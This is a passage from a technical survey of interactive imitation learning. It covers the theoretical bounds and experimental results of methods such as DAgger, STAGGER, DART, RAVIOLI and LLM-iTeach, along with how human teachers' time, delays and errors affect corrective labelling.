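shortfall ≤ 8*R* × log(2*B* ÷ δ) ÷ *n*

Here *R* is the maximum total reward in a run, *B* is the number of policies the learner can choose from, *n* is the number of demonstrations and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a neural network, log *B* stands for the complexity of the policies the network can represent. The bound applies to behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which sums log(1 ÷ probability the policy gave to the teacher's action) over all recorded steps.

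Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two possible teachers to show that interaction can't improve on this everywhere. A wrong action loses at most one point, which should suit DAgger, but the shortfall of any method, interactive or not, is still at least proportional to the length of the task divided by *n*.

The result assumes that the learner's network can represent the teacher's policy exactly and that the same network acts at every step. If each step has its own policy, DAgger can keep its old advantage. The strongest version also assumes that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state. If the teacher acts partly at random, the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of *n* instead of *n*, though interaction still brings no general improvement.

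Behaviour cloning's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in simulated walking or an Atari game, but it did when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy. The teachers were neural networks and each learner had the same architecture as its teacher, so the learner could represent the teacher exactly, which nobody can guarantee with a human teacher.

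### STAGGER: paying for one state at a time

A labelled run and a demonstration may contain the same number of actions, but an interactive method doesn't have to label the whole run. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count single labelled states. Their algorithm, STAGGER (State-wise DAgger), repeats four steps:

1. Let the current policy carry out a whole run.
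2. Pick one state from the run at random.
3. Ask the teacher for the right action in that state.
4. Update the policy before the next run.

After the last round, each new run uses a policy chosen at random from those produced in all the rounds. Labelling one state per run avoids collecting many labels before the policy can change.

Li and Zhang compare two bounds on the shortfall, for the same spending on labels:

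STAGGER: μ*H* × log *B* ÷ *N*

behaviour cloning: *RH* × log *B* ÷ (*CN*)

*H* is the number of steps in a run, *N* is the number of states STAGGER labels, and *R* and *B* are as before. μ is the recovery cost of one wrong action, written *u* in DAgger's bound. *C* is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs that could be collected with the resources needed for one interactive label. The second formula follows from Foster and colleagues' result, because the resources needed for *N* interactive labels would yield *CN* demonstrated pairs, or *CN* ÷ *H* complete demonstrations.

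Suppose *H* = 100, *R* = 100, μ = 5 and *C* = 4. Without the shared factor log *B* ÷ *N*, STAGGER's bound is 5 × 100 = 500 and behaviour cloning's is 100 × 100 ÷ 4 = 2,500, so STAGGER's is one fifth as large. It stays smaller as long as *C* is below *R* ÷ μ = 20.

| Price of an interactive label (*C*) | STAGGER | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 500 | 500 |
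| 40 | 500 | 250 |

These are upper bounds with constant factors left out, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 20. The comparison also ignores the effort of running the policy. To collect 1,000 labels, STAGGER needs 1,000 runs of 100 steps, and the teacher never sees 99 per cent of those steps. That is acceptable in a simulator but burdensome on a robot.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four walking and running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with runs of 1,000 steps and trained networks as the teachers. STAGGER often matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, although it gained less on the two easier tasks. The theory covers only actions chosen from a fixed list, but these robots have continuous actions, so the tests suggest that the advantage extends beyond what Li and Zhang proved.

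### WARM-STAGGER: demonstrations first

The states an untrained learner visits are a poor guide to which states need labels. If the learner drives off the road in the first second, STAGGER uses its labels on states that a few demonstrations would have taught the learner to avoid. WARM-STAGGER, also from Li and Zhang, discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its bound is roughly the smaller of the two above, with the behaviour-cloning bound depending on the number of demonstrations and the STAGGER bound on the number of interactive labels. In the worst case, the behaviour-cloning part is looser than before.

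Li and Zhang use an invented task to show that the combination can do much better than either source alone. A walker starts on a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. It occasionally moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area. The walker stays there for the rest of the run unless it knows the one action that leads out.

The teacher never makes the wrong step, so the demonstrations never include the rest area. Behaviour cloning avoids getting stuck there only if it learns the right action almost everywhere on the slope. STAGGER keeps falling off the cliff before it reaches the slope. WARM-STAGGER learns the cliff edge from the demonstrations, then enters the rest area and gets the missing label. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, WARM-STAGGER with 800 demonstrated pairs clearly outperformed both other methods for the same total labelling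 effort. With only 200 pairs, it still had to explore the edge first.

The gains were smaller on the MuJoCo robots. Li and Zhang gave every method the same budget, and WARM-STAGGER spent an eighth, a quarter or half of its budget on demonstrations. When both kinds of label counted equally against the budget, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER, and better on one robot. When interactive labels counted twice as much, WARM-STAGGER did best if the share of demonstrations was chosen well, but someone starting a new task wouldn't know the right share in advance.

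### The same number of labels in different states

DAgger usually ends up with more labels than the cloned policy it started from, so it is hard to tell whether the extra labels or the choice of states helped. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. A robot arm had to push objects aside until a gripper could reach a target, choosing among 16 movements while the arm blocked part of the camera's view.

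The teacher was a program, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, that knew the position of every object. In every state, it gave a probability for each of the 16 movements, which is more information than a person gives by naming one. The table shows success rates on 511 simulated test scenes, averaged over three training runs.

| States in the training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
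| Teacher's | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher's | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Teacher's and learner's (DAgger, three rounds) | 111,555 | 90.7% |

With equal labels and equal training time, labelling the learner's states instead of the teacher's raised success by 21.1 percentage points (95 per cent interval 18.3 to 23.9). Quadrupling the labels on the teacher's states made up only part of the difference. Boyalakuntla and colleagues don't specify which learner visited the 26,373 states. If it had already trained on demonstrations, as in DAgger, those demonstrations also needed labels, so the total number of labels was higher than the table shows.

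The result doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues, because the learner couldn't represent the teacher's policy. When an object is hidden behind the arm, two scenes may look the same to the learner while the teacher sees that they need different pushes. The learner will then make mistakes that no demonstration contains, however many it gets.

Comparisons using human labellers have been less favourable to interaction. In Mandlekar and colleagues' tests, HG-DAgger's takeovers helped about as much as the same number of steps of full demonstrations, and only IWR did clearly better. When students in Laskey and colleagues' study labelled the robot's attempts on video, DAgger did worse than extra demonstrations. People's labels, unlike a program's, may be less reliable in some of the states the learner reaches.

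### Adding noise to demonstrations

A teacher can also demonstrate recoveries without the learner driving. DART (Laskey et al., 2017) adds random noise to the controls during a demonstration and records the teacher's response. If the noise pushes the car to the right, the teacher steers it back, so the dataset gains an example of recovery.

The noise should push the car where the learner's own errors would take it. As Wang and Kantor explain, DART measures how the learner's actions differ from the teacher's and sets

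noise covariance = (α ÷ *T*) × error covariance ÷ total error variance

*T* is the number of steps, and α is an estimate of the error the finished policy will make over a run. Suppose the learner's average squared error is 0.03 in steering and 0.01 in acceleration, and the two errors are uncorrelated. If α ÷ *T* = 0.08, the noise has a variance of 0.06 in steering and 0.02 in acceleration. These variances have the same ratio as the measured errors and add up to α ÷ *T*.

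Wang and Kantor object that the teacher has to work against the noise, and that finding a good α by trial and error requires new demonstrations for each value tried. Their Policy-Calibrated DAgger adds the disturbance after recording. To choose its size, they simulate the policy following a recorded path, blending its actions with the teacher's to keep it close to the path. They repeat this with 13 blending strengths and extrapolate to the error the policy would make with no help.

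The method still uses takeovers, so it supplements interaction instead of replacing it. All the takeovers came from a path-planning program. The table shows success rates for a three-joint arm that had to reach a target among obstacles.

| Training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 79.9% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | 82.0% | 86.2% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

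Behaviour cloning on the 500 original demonstrations reached 68.0 per cent. The artificial examples saved roughly two rounds of takeovers, since the new method did slightly better after two rounds than HG-DAgger did after four. The best amount of noise fell as the policy improved, and a fixed setting is risky because noise that helped in the first round later held the policy back.

On a harder task with camera images, success after one round was 68.8 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for HG-DAgger, but with standard errors of 4 to 6 points. The method requires a formula for returning to the recorded path, which is simple when the actions are joint positions. It reused the original images for the shifted positions because there were no new ones.

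### Which states to ask about

A learner that chooses its own actions can also skip asking for labels it can already predict. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for this with guarantees that the practical gates lack. Its algorithm, RAVIOLI, considers every model that fits the past labels nearly as well as the current one. It skips a label only if the current model scores its best action so far above the others that none of those models could rank a different action first.

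Suppose the only choices are left and right, and a model's score runs from −1 (certainly left) to +1 (certainly right). The current model's score is 0.3, and other models that fit the past labels give scores up to 0.4 away. The true score could therefore be −0.1, which means left, so the learner requests a label. If the current score were 0.6, every model that fits would choose right, and the learner would not request one. If the teacher's true model is among those that fit, the learner chooses the teacher's preferred action whenever it does not request a label.

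For a single decision repeated many times, the bounds on extra mistakes and on questions are roughly

extra mistakes: log *B* ÷ ε

questions: *E* × log *B* ÷ ε²

*B* is the number of models, and ε is the smallest gap between the teacher's probabilities for the best and second-best actions. *E*, the eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of states in which the labels for earlier states can still leave the next label undetermined. For a linear model, *E* roughly equals the number of features. Neither bound grows with the number of decisions, so a learner that keeps driving should eventually ask for almost no labels. For tasks with many steps, both bounds grow roughly with the square of the number of steps per task.

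*E* can be very large for flexible models, and no rule can avoid this entirely. Sekhari and colleagues describe a set of 100 models and a problem with 10,000 decisions where any method that asks for fewer than 100 labels will, in some cases, make at least 100 extra mistakes, even though a handful of labels might seem enough to tell 100 models apart.

On a pole-balancing task with a simulated teacher, RAVIOLI took more attempts than DAgger to reach the top score but made far fewer queries. The experiment used a tiny network and approximated the search for the most distant model that still fits the data, because an exact search is impractical for neural networks. The variance of an ensemble, which several gates use, takes less computation but is a less reliable measure of roughly the same quantity.

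### How many rounds of interaction

Labels can also arrive in many small batches or a few large ones. Li and Zhang studied this in their earlier work on choosing actions from a fixed list, using LOGGER, a family of algorithms that learn a weight for each policy in a random mixture. If one policy disagrees with the teacher in 10 per cent of states and another in 30 per cent, an equal mixture of the two disagrees in 20 per cent. The loss is therefore linear in the weights, even when the policies are decision trees or other rules with no smooth parameters, so LOGGER can use standard online methods for linear losses.

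The LOGGER-M version needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the average regret per round down to ε, while LOGGER-ME needs only on the order of 1/ε. Both need on the order of 1/ε² labels. With ε = 0.05 and other factors left out, each version needs 400 labels, which LOGGER-M collects over 400 rounds and LOGGER-ME over 20. LOGGER-ME needs fewer rounds because it partly predicts the next loss from information the learner already has.

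The number of rounds affects *C*, the teacher's time per label in STAGGER's bound, measured here in actions. For the busy teacher from the first section, each switch takes as long as 25 actions. A request for a single label takes two switches and one answer, so *C* = 51 and the earlier example favours demonstrations. With 20 labels per request, *C* falls to (50 + 20) ÷ 20 = 3.5. The version of STAGGER that Li and Zhang analyse asks for one label at a time, which suits a programmed teacher better than a human one.

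### When interaction pays

The extra effort of interactive labelling matters less when mistakes are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues' forest pilot labelled recordings at a third of their real speed, so *C*, the relative effort of an interactive label, is about 3. By Li and Zhang's bounds, interaction then saves effort if the most reward that one wrong action can lose is less than a third of the most that a whole run can earn. Beside a cliff, where a single mistake can lose everything, μ equals *R*, so interaction saves effort only if *C* is below 1, which is rare.

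Interaction can also save labels when the teacher's behaviour is too complicated to copy but its recoveries are simple. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the teacher's first action follows a very complex pattern and a simple second action can repair any mistake. DAgger can learn the repair from a few runs without learning the pattern. A method that learns only from demonstrations has to learn the pattern, because a learner that gets the first step wrong reaches states the teacher never showed it.

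However, asking for actions doesn't by itself overcome a learner's limits. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different sizes to copy a teacher with two layers of 64 units each. At full size, both behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on four simple control tasks, but both got worse as the learner shrank. DAgger still trains the learner to reproduce the teacher's actions, including choices that make no difference. For example, a small network copying a driver who habitually passes red cones on the left and blue ones on the right may waste capacity on learning the colours.

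Viano and colleagues' own algorithm, OVI, needs only a network that can represent each action's value, and both sides of the cone have the same value. It works through the task one time step at a time. After the teacher labels the states the learner reaches at that step, OVI looks for the value function that rates the teacher's actions furthest above the learner's. It then shifts the learner towards the actions this function rates highly, and repeats. Once no candidate function shows a large gap between the two, the learner must earn nearly as much reward as the teacher, because the teacher's true value function is one of the candidates.

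OVI did best at every network size, although all the teachers were programs. Viano and colleagues also prove that demonstrations can't replace the interaction here, because in some tasks a learner that can represent only the values needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states.

In theory, interaction helps most when the teacher makes random mistakes. Suppose a task needs 20 right choices in a row and the teacher makes each one correctly three times out of four. Only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, of demonstrations succeed, so the later states rarely appear in the data. An interactive learner can ask several times in the first state, follow the most common answer and move on to the next. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, in some tasks, the number of noisy demonstrations a learner needs grows exponentially with the task's length, while their interactive method avoids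 this growth. Their guarantee requires the teacher to be right more than half the time, but only along the best route, so the teacher may be unsure in the strange states a learner reaches. Asking repeatedly doesn't help if the teacher makes the same mistake every time.

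## The human's time, attention and errors, and what models can take over

A count of labels measures only part of the work of correcting a learner, the act of steering or giving a label. The person also has to watch for mistakes and decide what the learner should have done. If a request for help interrupts other work, they also need time to take in the scene and, afterwards, to return to what they were doing.

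Suppose we want 100 labels from the driving example, at five labels a second. In a comparison with invented times, one teacher watches the car for ten minutes and supplies the labels in a few short takeovers. A second teacher does other work until the car signals for help. Each request takes 11 seconds of the second teacher's time: 5 to take in the scene, 1 to decide and 5 to return to the other work.

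| How the 100 labels arrive | Watching | Deciding | Acting | Switching attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During ten minutes of watching | 580 s | (while watching) | 20 s | 0 s | 600 s |
| 5 requests for 20 labels each | 0 s | 5 s | 20 s | 50 s | 75 s |
| 100 requests for 1 label each | 0 s | 100 s | 20 s | 1,000 s | 1,120 s |

With these figures, answering requests takes less time than watching if the learner makes at most 52 requests. If switching took 15 seconds each way, the limit would drop to 18. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how quickly people recover their attention, which studies of corrective feedback seldom measure. The card game in Hoque and colleagues' ThriftyDAgger study is only an indirect measure of this recovery, because the number of pairs people found also depended on how long they spent controlling robots.

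### Ratings of workload

Few corrective methods have been tested in studies where people rated how hard the work was. Most papers report at best a count of labels or takeovers. In the BlenDAgger study, 14 novices reported no clear difference in workload between BlenDAgger and HG-DAgger. The ten people in the ThriftyDAgger study found some ways of deciding when the human takes over more frustrating than others.

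The largest difference in reported workload comes from Easy-IIL, a method from March 2026 in which a program does most of the operating. Ten people used it and three standard methods (HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius) to teach a simulated robot arm two tasks, and five of them also taught a real arm two tasks. They rated each method from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, where lower is better. Depending on the task, the average across the six scales was between 25.3 and 38.3 for Easy-IIL and between 56.5 and 81.7 for the best-rated standard method.

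Zhang and colleagues report that the difference is significant at the 1 per cent level. Five pairs of ratings can't reach that level in the test they used, so for the real tasks they must have used pooled or repeated ratings. The ratings fell by a little more than half, while the share of actions that people performed fell to about a tenth. People still had to watch the robot throughout, which may explain why the work didn't feel ten times lighter.

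### How people's labels go wrong

Some human errors are predictable. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021), 34 people labelled twelve recordings of a simulated car heading for a target. They showed what the car should have done by turning a steering wheel that didn't control it. A path planner supplied the best steering at each moment for comparison. Some people tended to turn too far and others not far enough, and some labels came late and others early.

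Their method, MIND MELD, describes each person's habits with a few learned numbers. A network combines these with the labels the person gave around the same moment and predicts

error = person's label − best label

If a teacher in the running example gives −0.3 and the network predicts an error of −0.1, the corrected label is −0.3 − (−0.1) = −0.2. This correction improved people's labels by 63 per cent on a recording held out from training. The learned numbers correlated strongly with over-steering and with delay, but not significantly with personality or driving experience. Schrum and colleagues didn't train a driving policy on the corrected labels in this study, so the result doesn't show how much better a learner would drive. The method also needs practice tasks with a known best answer, and it treats any other good route as an error.

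How often people make mistakes also depends on the kind of feedback they give. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues had 20 students teach the same algorithm to solve Mountain Car. Ten judged the car's last action, and ten told it which way to accelerate next. All 20 heard the best strategy beforehand and initially had half a second per step to respond.

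The action advice was almost twice as accurate as the judgements, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. People who gave action advice also advised on more than twice as many steps. They advised on almost twice the share of available steps, but the evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant only because they set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05.

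They suspect that delay caused much of the difference in accuracy. The car usually needs to accelerate in the same direction for many steps, so advice to go right is probably still correct one step late. An untrained learner, however, acts almost at random, so a late "bad" often applies to a different action from the one the teacher meant. The errors in the action advice fit this explanation, since they clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. On average, 66 per cent of the judges' feedback was praise.

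The main advantage of judging is that the teacher doesn't have to know the right action. Everyone knew the best strategy, so the experiment was unfavourable to judgement in this respect.

### Late takeovers

Delay causes more serious problems when the signal is a takeover. Suppose the car in the running example starts to drift while the teacher is looking at a phone, and the teacher takes over six seconds later, just before the car would hit a tree. HG-DAgger stores the emergency swerve but no example of how to correct the drift early. If Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) counts the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, it marks only the last three seconds and treats the first three, including the original mistake, as good driving. A longer window would include the mistake, but when the teacher takes over promptly, it would also penalise steps where the car drove well.

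Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, proposed a remedy in October 2026 called Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI). They assume that people take over when recent errors add up to more than they will tolerate, and that distracted people tolerate more. After each takeover, or once all the data are in, the teacher rates how late it was:

1. The learner had made a minor mistake.
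2. It had made a serious mistake that would have led to a crash within ten steps, or had missed a clear chance to finish the task.
3. It was about to fail unless someone acted immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

A network then learns a cost for every action by comparing short stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover at level 3 should have a higher total cost than a stretch without a takeover at level 3 or below. The network's probability that the first stretch is worse is

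*e*^(first total) ÷ (*e*^(first total) + *e*^(second total))

With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 0.73, and training pushes it towards 1. Since only the totals matter, the method can assign different costs to the steps before a takeover. Steps that also occur in uninterrupted stretches should end up with low costs.

Comparisons alone leave the costs too loosely defined, so Zhu and colleagues also add random noise to the teacher's actions and train the network to output the size of the noise. If the teacher steers −0.2 and the noise turns this into 0.1, the cost should be 0.3. The final policy copies the teacher wherever the teacher acted and tries to keep the cost low in every state:

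loss = cost² + ‖policy's action − teacher's action‖²

Human experts supervised the learner in three simulated traffic tasks. The table shows how often, in per cent, the finished policy crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Motorway | Roundabout | Left turn at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85 | 36 | 45 |
| EIL | 100 | 30 | 44 |
| LfDI | 34 | 24 | 40 |

LfDI also drove almost twice as far as HG-DAgger on the motorway and completed the roundabout more often (72 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent). The two completed the turn at the junction about equally often. EIL drove fastest on the motorway but always crashed, probably because it had learned to treat early mistakes as good driving.

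When Zhu and colleagues replaced the expert's ratings with the level of delay they had asked the expert to aim for, failures on the motorway rose from 34 to 58 per cent. Without the noise-based costs, failures rose to 99 per cent. The motorway task took more than 2,200 takeovers. If each rating took three seconds, rating them would add nearly two hours to the expert's work.

The experts had been told to react later as training went on, but some delays arose naturally, when an expert failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover. To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues used a program to supervise a simulated humanoid robot and trained HG-DAgger on equally large datasets with different delays. Its reward was 4,165 with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones, a drop of about a fifth.

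### What simulated teachers leave out

Simulated teachers make experiments easy to run and repeat, but they build in assumptions about accuracy, timing and the choice of states. Many always give the right label, or replace a fixed share of their labels with random ones. In Laskey and colleagues' grid worlds, making 30 per cent of the labels random slowed DAgger and ordinary demonstrations about equally, and both still reached the teacher's performance. When people taught a real robot, DAgger did worse than demonstrations. On attempts held out from training, its networks also predicted the teachers' labels with an average error of 3.4 millimetres in the arm's movement, compared with 2.1 for demonstrations.

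Random errors cancel out over many labels, but habits such as over-steering don't. If the right steering is −0.2, a thousand labels from someone who always turns 0.1 too far average −0.3, and more labels from the same person won't correct the error.

A simulated teacher can also hide differences between kinds of feedback. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Griffith and colleagues in which a simulated person gave either action advice or judgements. Action advice helped more at most levels of accuracy, partly because it contains more information. Choosing among eight actions conveys three bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no. The advantage may be larger with real teachers, because people's action advice was also more accurate than their judgements.

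Most simulated teachers respond in the same step, and many, like ICoPro's, choose which states to correct by comparing exact values or actions. People react late, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that they tend to step in after a lack of progress. Replacing a simulated teacher with a person can therefore change which states get labels as well as how good the labels are.

Zhu and colleagues note that most robotics research on learning from preferences uses a program in place of people because of the cost. The program's perfect consistency can also be a drawback, because always picking the better of two attempts doesn't show how much better it is. When a person prefers one attempt only six times out of ten, that shows the two are close. Bignold and colleagues suggest building simulated teachers from measurements of real ones, as Teegavarapu and colleagues later did for takeovers.

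### Programs that take over the controls

A program can also do part of the teacher's work during training. In Easy-IIL, a person demonstrates the task once and marks which parts need precision, such as the moments around a grasp. An "assistant expert" then finds the same object in new camera images, calculates how far it has moved or turned since the demonstration, and adjusts the recorded movement to match. The assistant produces the remaining demonstrations while the person watches and steps in if the assistant is about to fail.

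Once a first policy exists, the assistant shares control with it, much as the teacher does in DAgger. The assistant acts with probability 0.7 in round one and 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, in round four. Control switches between them only every eight actions, because the policy plans several actions at a time. The policy never acts in the parts that need precision, and training excludes the actions it takes.

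The final success rates were, on average, within 4 percentage points of the standard methods' rates. People performed only 4.6 and 2.8 per cent of the actions in the initial demonstrations for the two simulated tasks, compared with all of them under the standard methods. With 30 demonstrations, the learner succeeded slightly less often than the assistant on both tasks, but with 80 it surpassed the assistant, reaching 97.8 and 94.4 per cent compared with 91.7 and 88.9.

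The assistant also makes mistakes, though. While hanging a cup, it once gripped the cup at an angle that could have made it fall, and the person had to take over. Someone has to watch for these errors even during the initial demonstrations.

UniIntervene++, which Lin and colleagues released in October 2026, automates takeovers in reinforcement learning on a real robot. It builds on HIL-SERL and chooses among three controllers: the learner, a correction that steers the arm back to a successful demonstration, and a program called CodePolicy that works through the task using estimated object positions. A scheduler learns the value of handing control to each one, with the target

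value = task reward − charges for help and time + γ^*k* × best value afterwards

where *k* is the number of steps the controller runs. With γ = 0.97, reaching a state worth 0.8 is worth 0.69 after 5 steps but only 0.44 after 20, before the charges. The scheduler therefore favours quick help, and no help once the learner can manage alone.

A scheduler that relied too much on the two helpers would never detect that the learner had improved. The system therefore regularly reserves a period in which only the learner acts. These periods get longer if the learner keeps making enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. On a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training.

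Across five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 54 per cent for HIL-SERL. The final success rate was 90 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for HIL-SERL. The robot still received help for 56 per cent of the steps, but the two automatic controllers provided almost all of it, so people rarely had to take control.

The saving in human time is also smaller than it looks. Training on the ring task lasted 131 minutes, and people controlled the robot for 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But a person was still available to override the system for safety, and Lin and colleagues don't count the time spent watching. If someone watched throughout, the training still took more than two hours of their time.

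Most of the benefit seems to depend on CodePolicy. Without it, the learner never succeeded at moving the ring or folding a towel in the same training time, while removing the other helper left success rates of 50 and 47 per cent. Someone therefore has to supply a program that can already do much of the task. The program can also misjudge where objects are, and the task can fail even when the program finishes its plan.

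### A language model as the teacher

A language model can write such a program. *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Werner, Chu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LLM-iTeach. Before training starts, Llama 3 breaks a short task description into steps, then writes code that chooses an action for each step and checks when to move to the next. Running this code is much faster than querying the language model for every action, which matters because the learner needs feedback 20 times a second.

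The program compares its own action with the learner's. If their directions differ by less than 20 degrees, it approves the learner's action and the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot carries out the program's action, which becomes a corrective label. In training, each corrective label is weighted by the number of steps in the attempt divided by the number of corrections, so 25 corrections in 100 steps each count four times as much as an approved action. Because the program checks only direction, it can approve a movement that goes the right way but too far.

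Werner and colleagues compared LLM-iTeach with CEILing, a similar method with a human teacher, on four simulated tasks. After 100 training attempts, the human-taught learner succeeded 91 per cent of the time and LLM-iTeach 85 per cent. LLM-iTeach needed 400 attempts to reach 93 per cent. The human results come from an earlier paper, so this isn't a controlled comparison between a person and a language model. The results suggest that LLM-iTeach can make up for poorer teaching with more attempts, which take little effort in a simulator but much more on a real robot.

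The same learner can receive either kind of feedback, so the experiments also show what each contributes. With approvals alone and no demonstrations, the learner never completed a task. After ten demonstrations, approvals added almost nothing. Corrections alone brought the learner to about its teacher's level, and corrections and approvals together took it beyond that, probably because approved actions let it try small variations of its own. The approval signal was only ever positive, so these results are weak evidence about methods such as Deep TAMER, which also learn from negative feedback.

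The program's errors are different from a tired person's. It receives exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have, but it has no information about the objects' sizes or which positions the arm can reach. To close a microwave, it reached for the handle, although pushing any part of the door would have worked. The learner it taught succeeded 82 per cent of the time on that task, compared with 92 per cent for the human-taught learner. Small errors also add up on longer tasks. The program stacked three blocks in 36 per cent of its own attempts, and its learner did so in only 10 per cent.

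### When the teacher can't help either

Each query to a teacher model costs money, which leads to a different kind of gate. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied web agents, which complete tasks on websites by clicking and typing. A small language model attempts a series of tasks. When it fails one, a larger model, GPT-4o, can try the same task, and the small model trains on the difference between the two attempts. GPT-4o starts the task from the beginning, so its demonstration, unlike a DAgger label, doesn't show how to recover from the small model's mistake.

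Earlier gates estimate whether the learner needs help. Here the learner has already failed, so the gate estimates whether the *teacher* would succeed. It looks up earlier failures on similar tasks and takes a weighted average:

estimated chance = total weight of tasks the teacher solved ÷ total weight of all similar tasks

Suppose three earlier tasks have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the teacher solved only the first. The estimate is 0.8 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.53, which is above the threshold of 0.35 used on one of the benchmarks, so the system queries the teacher. If the teacher had solved only the third, the estimate would be 0.13 and the system would continue without a query. When there are too few similar earlier tasks, the system queries the teacher anyway.

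The method then shortens both attempts before training. It keeps the three or four actions from the teacher's attempt that the small model is least likely to take, and the actions from the failed attempt that the small model is most likely to repeat. In a task about an autocomplete box, this kept the step that opened the list of suggestions and dropped the final click on "submit", which the small model could already do.

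The table shows the effect on two benchmarks with two training methods, DPO and SimPO. Both methods make the teacher's actions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

| Benchmark and training method | Teacher calls | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 87 → 65 | 37.5 → 40.5 of 125 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 76.5 → 63.5 | 44.5 → 40.5 of 125 |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 105 → 76.5 | 41 → 39 of 150 |
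| TimeWarp, SimPO | 97.5 → 77 | 50 → 46 of 150 |

On average, the method made 22.6 per cent fewer teacher calls and used 52.1 per cent less computing for training. Success rates fell in three of the four cases, though Zhang and colleagues describe them as comparable.

The gate is only moderately accurate. In a replay of 111 failures from TimeWarp, of which the teacher could solve 40, the gate called the teacher on 85, including 35 of the 40 it could solve. Choosing 85 failures at random would have included about 31. In one MiniWoB run with the full method, 28 of 66 calls still produced nothing useful. The gate's mistakes can also persist, because it gets no feedback on whether the teacher would have solved the tasks it skips. A stronger teacher would fail less often, so this kind of gate would have fewer wasted calls to prevent.
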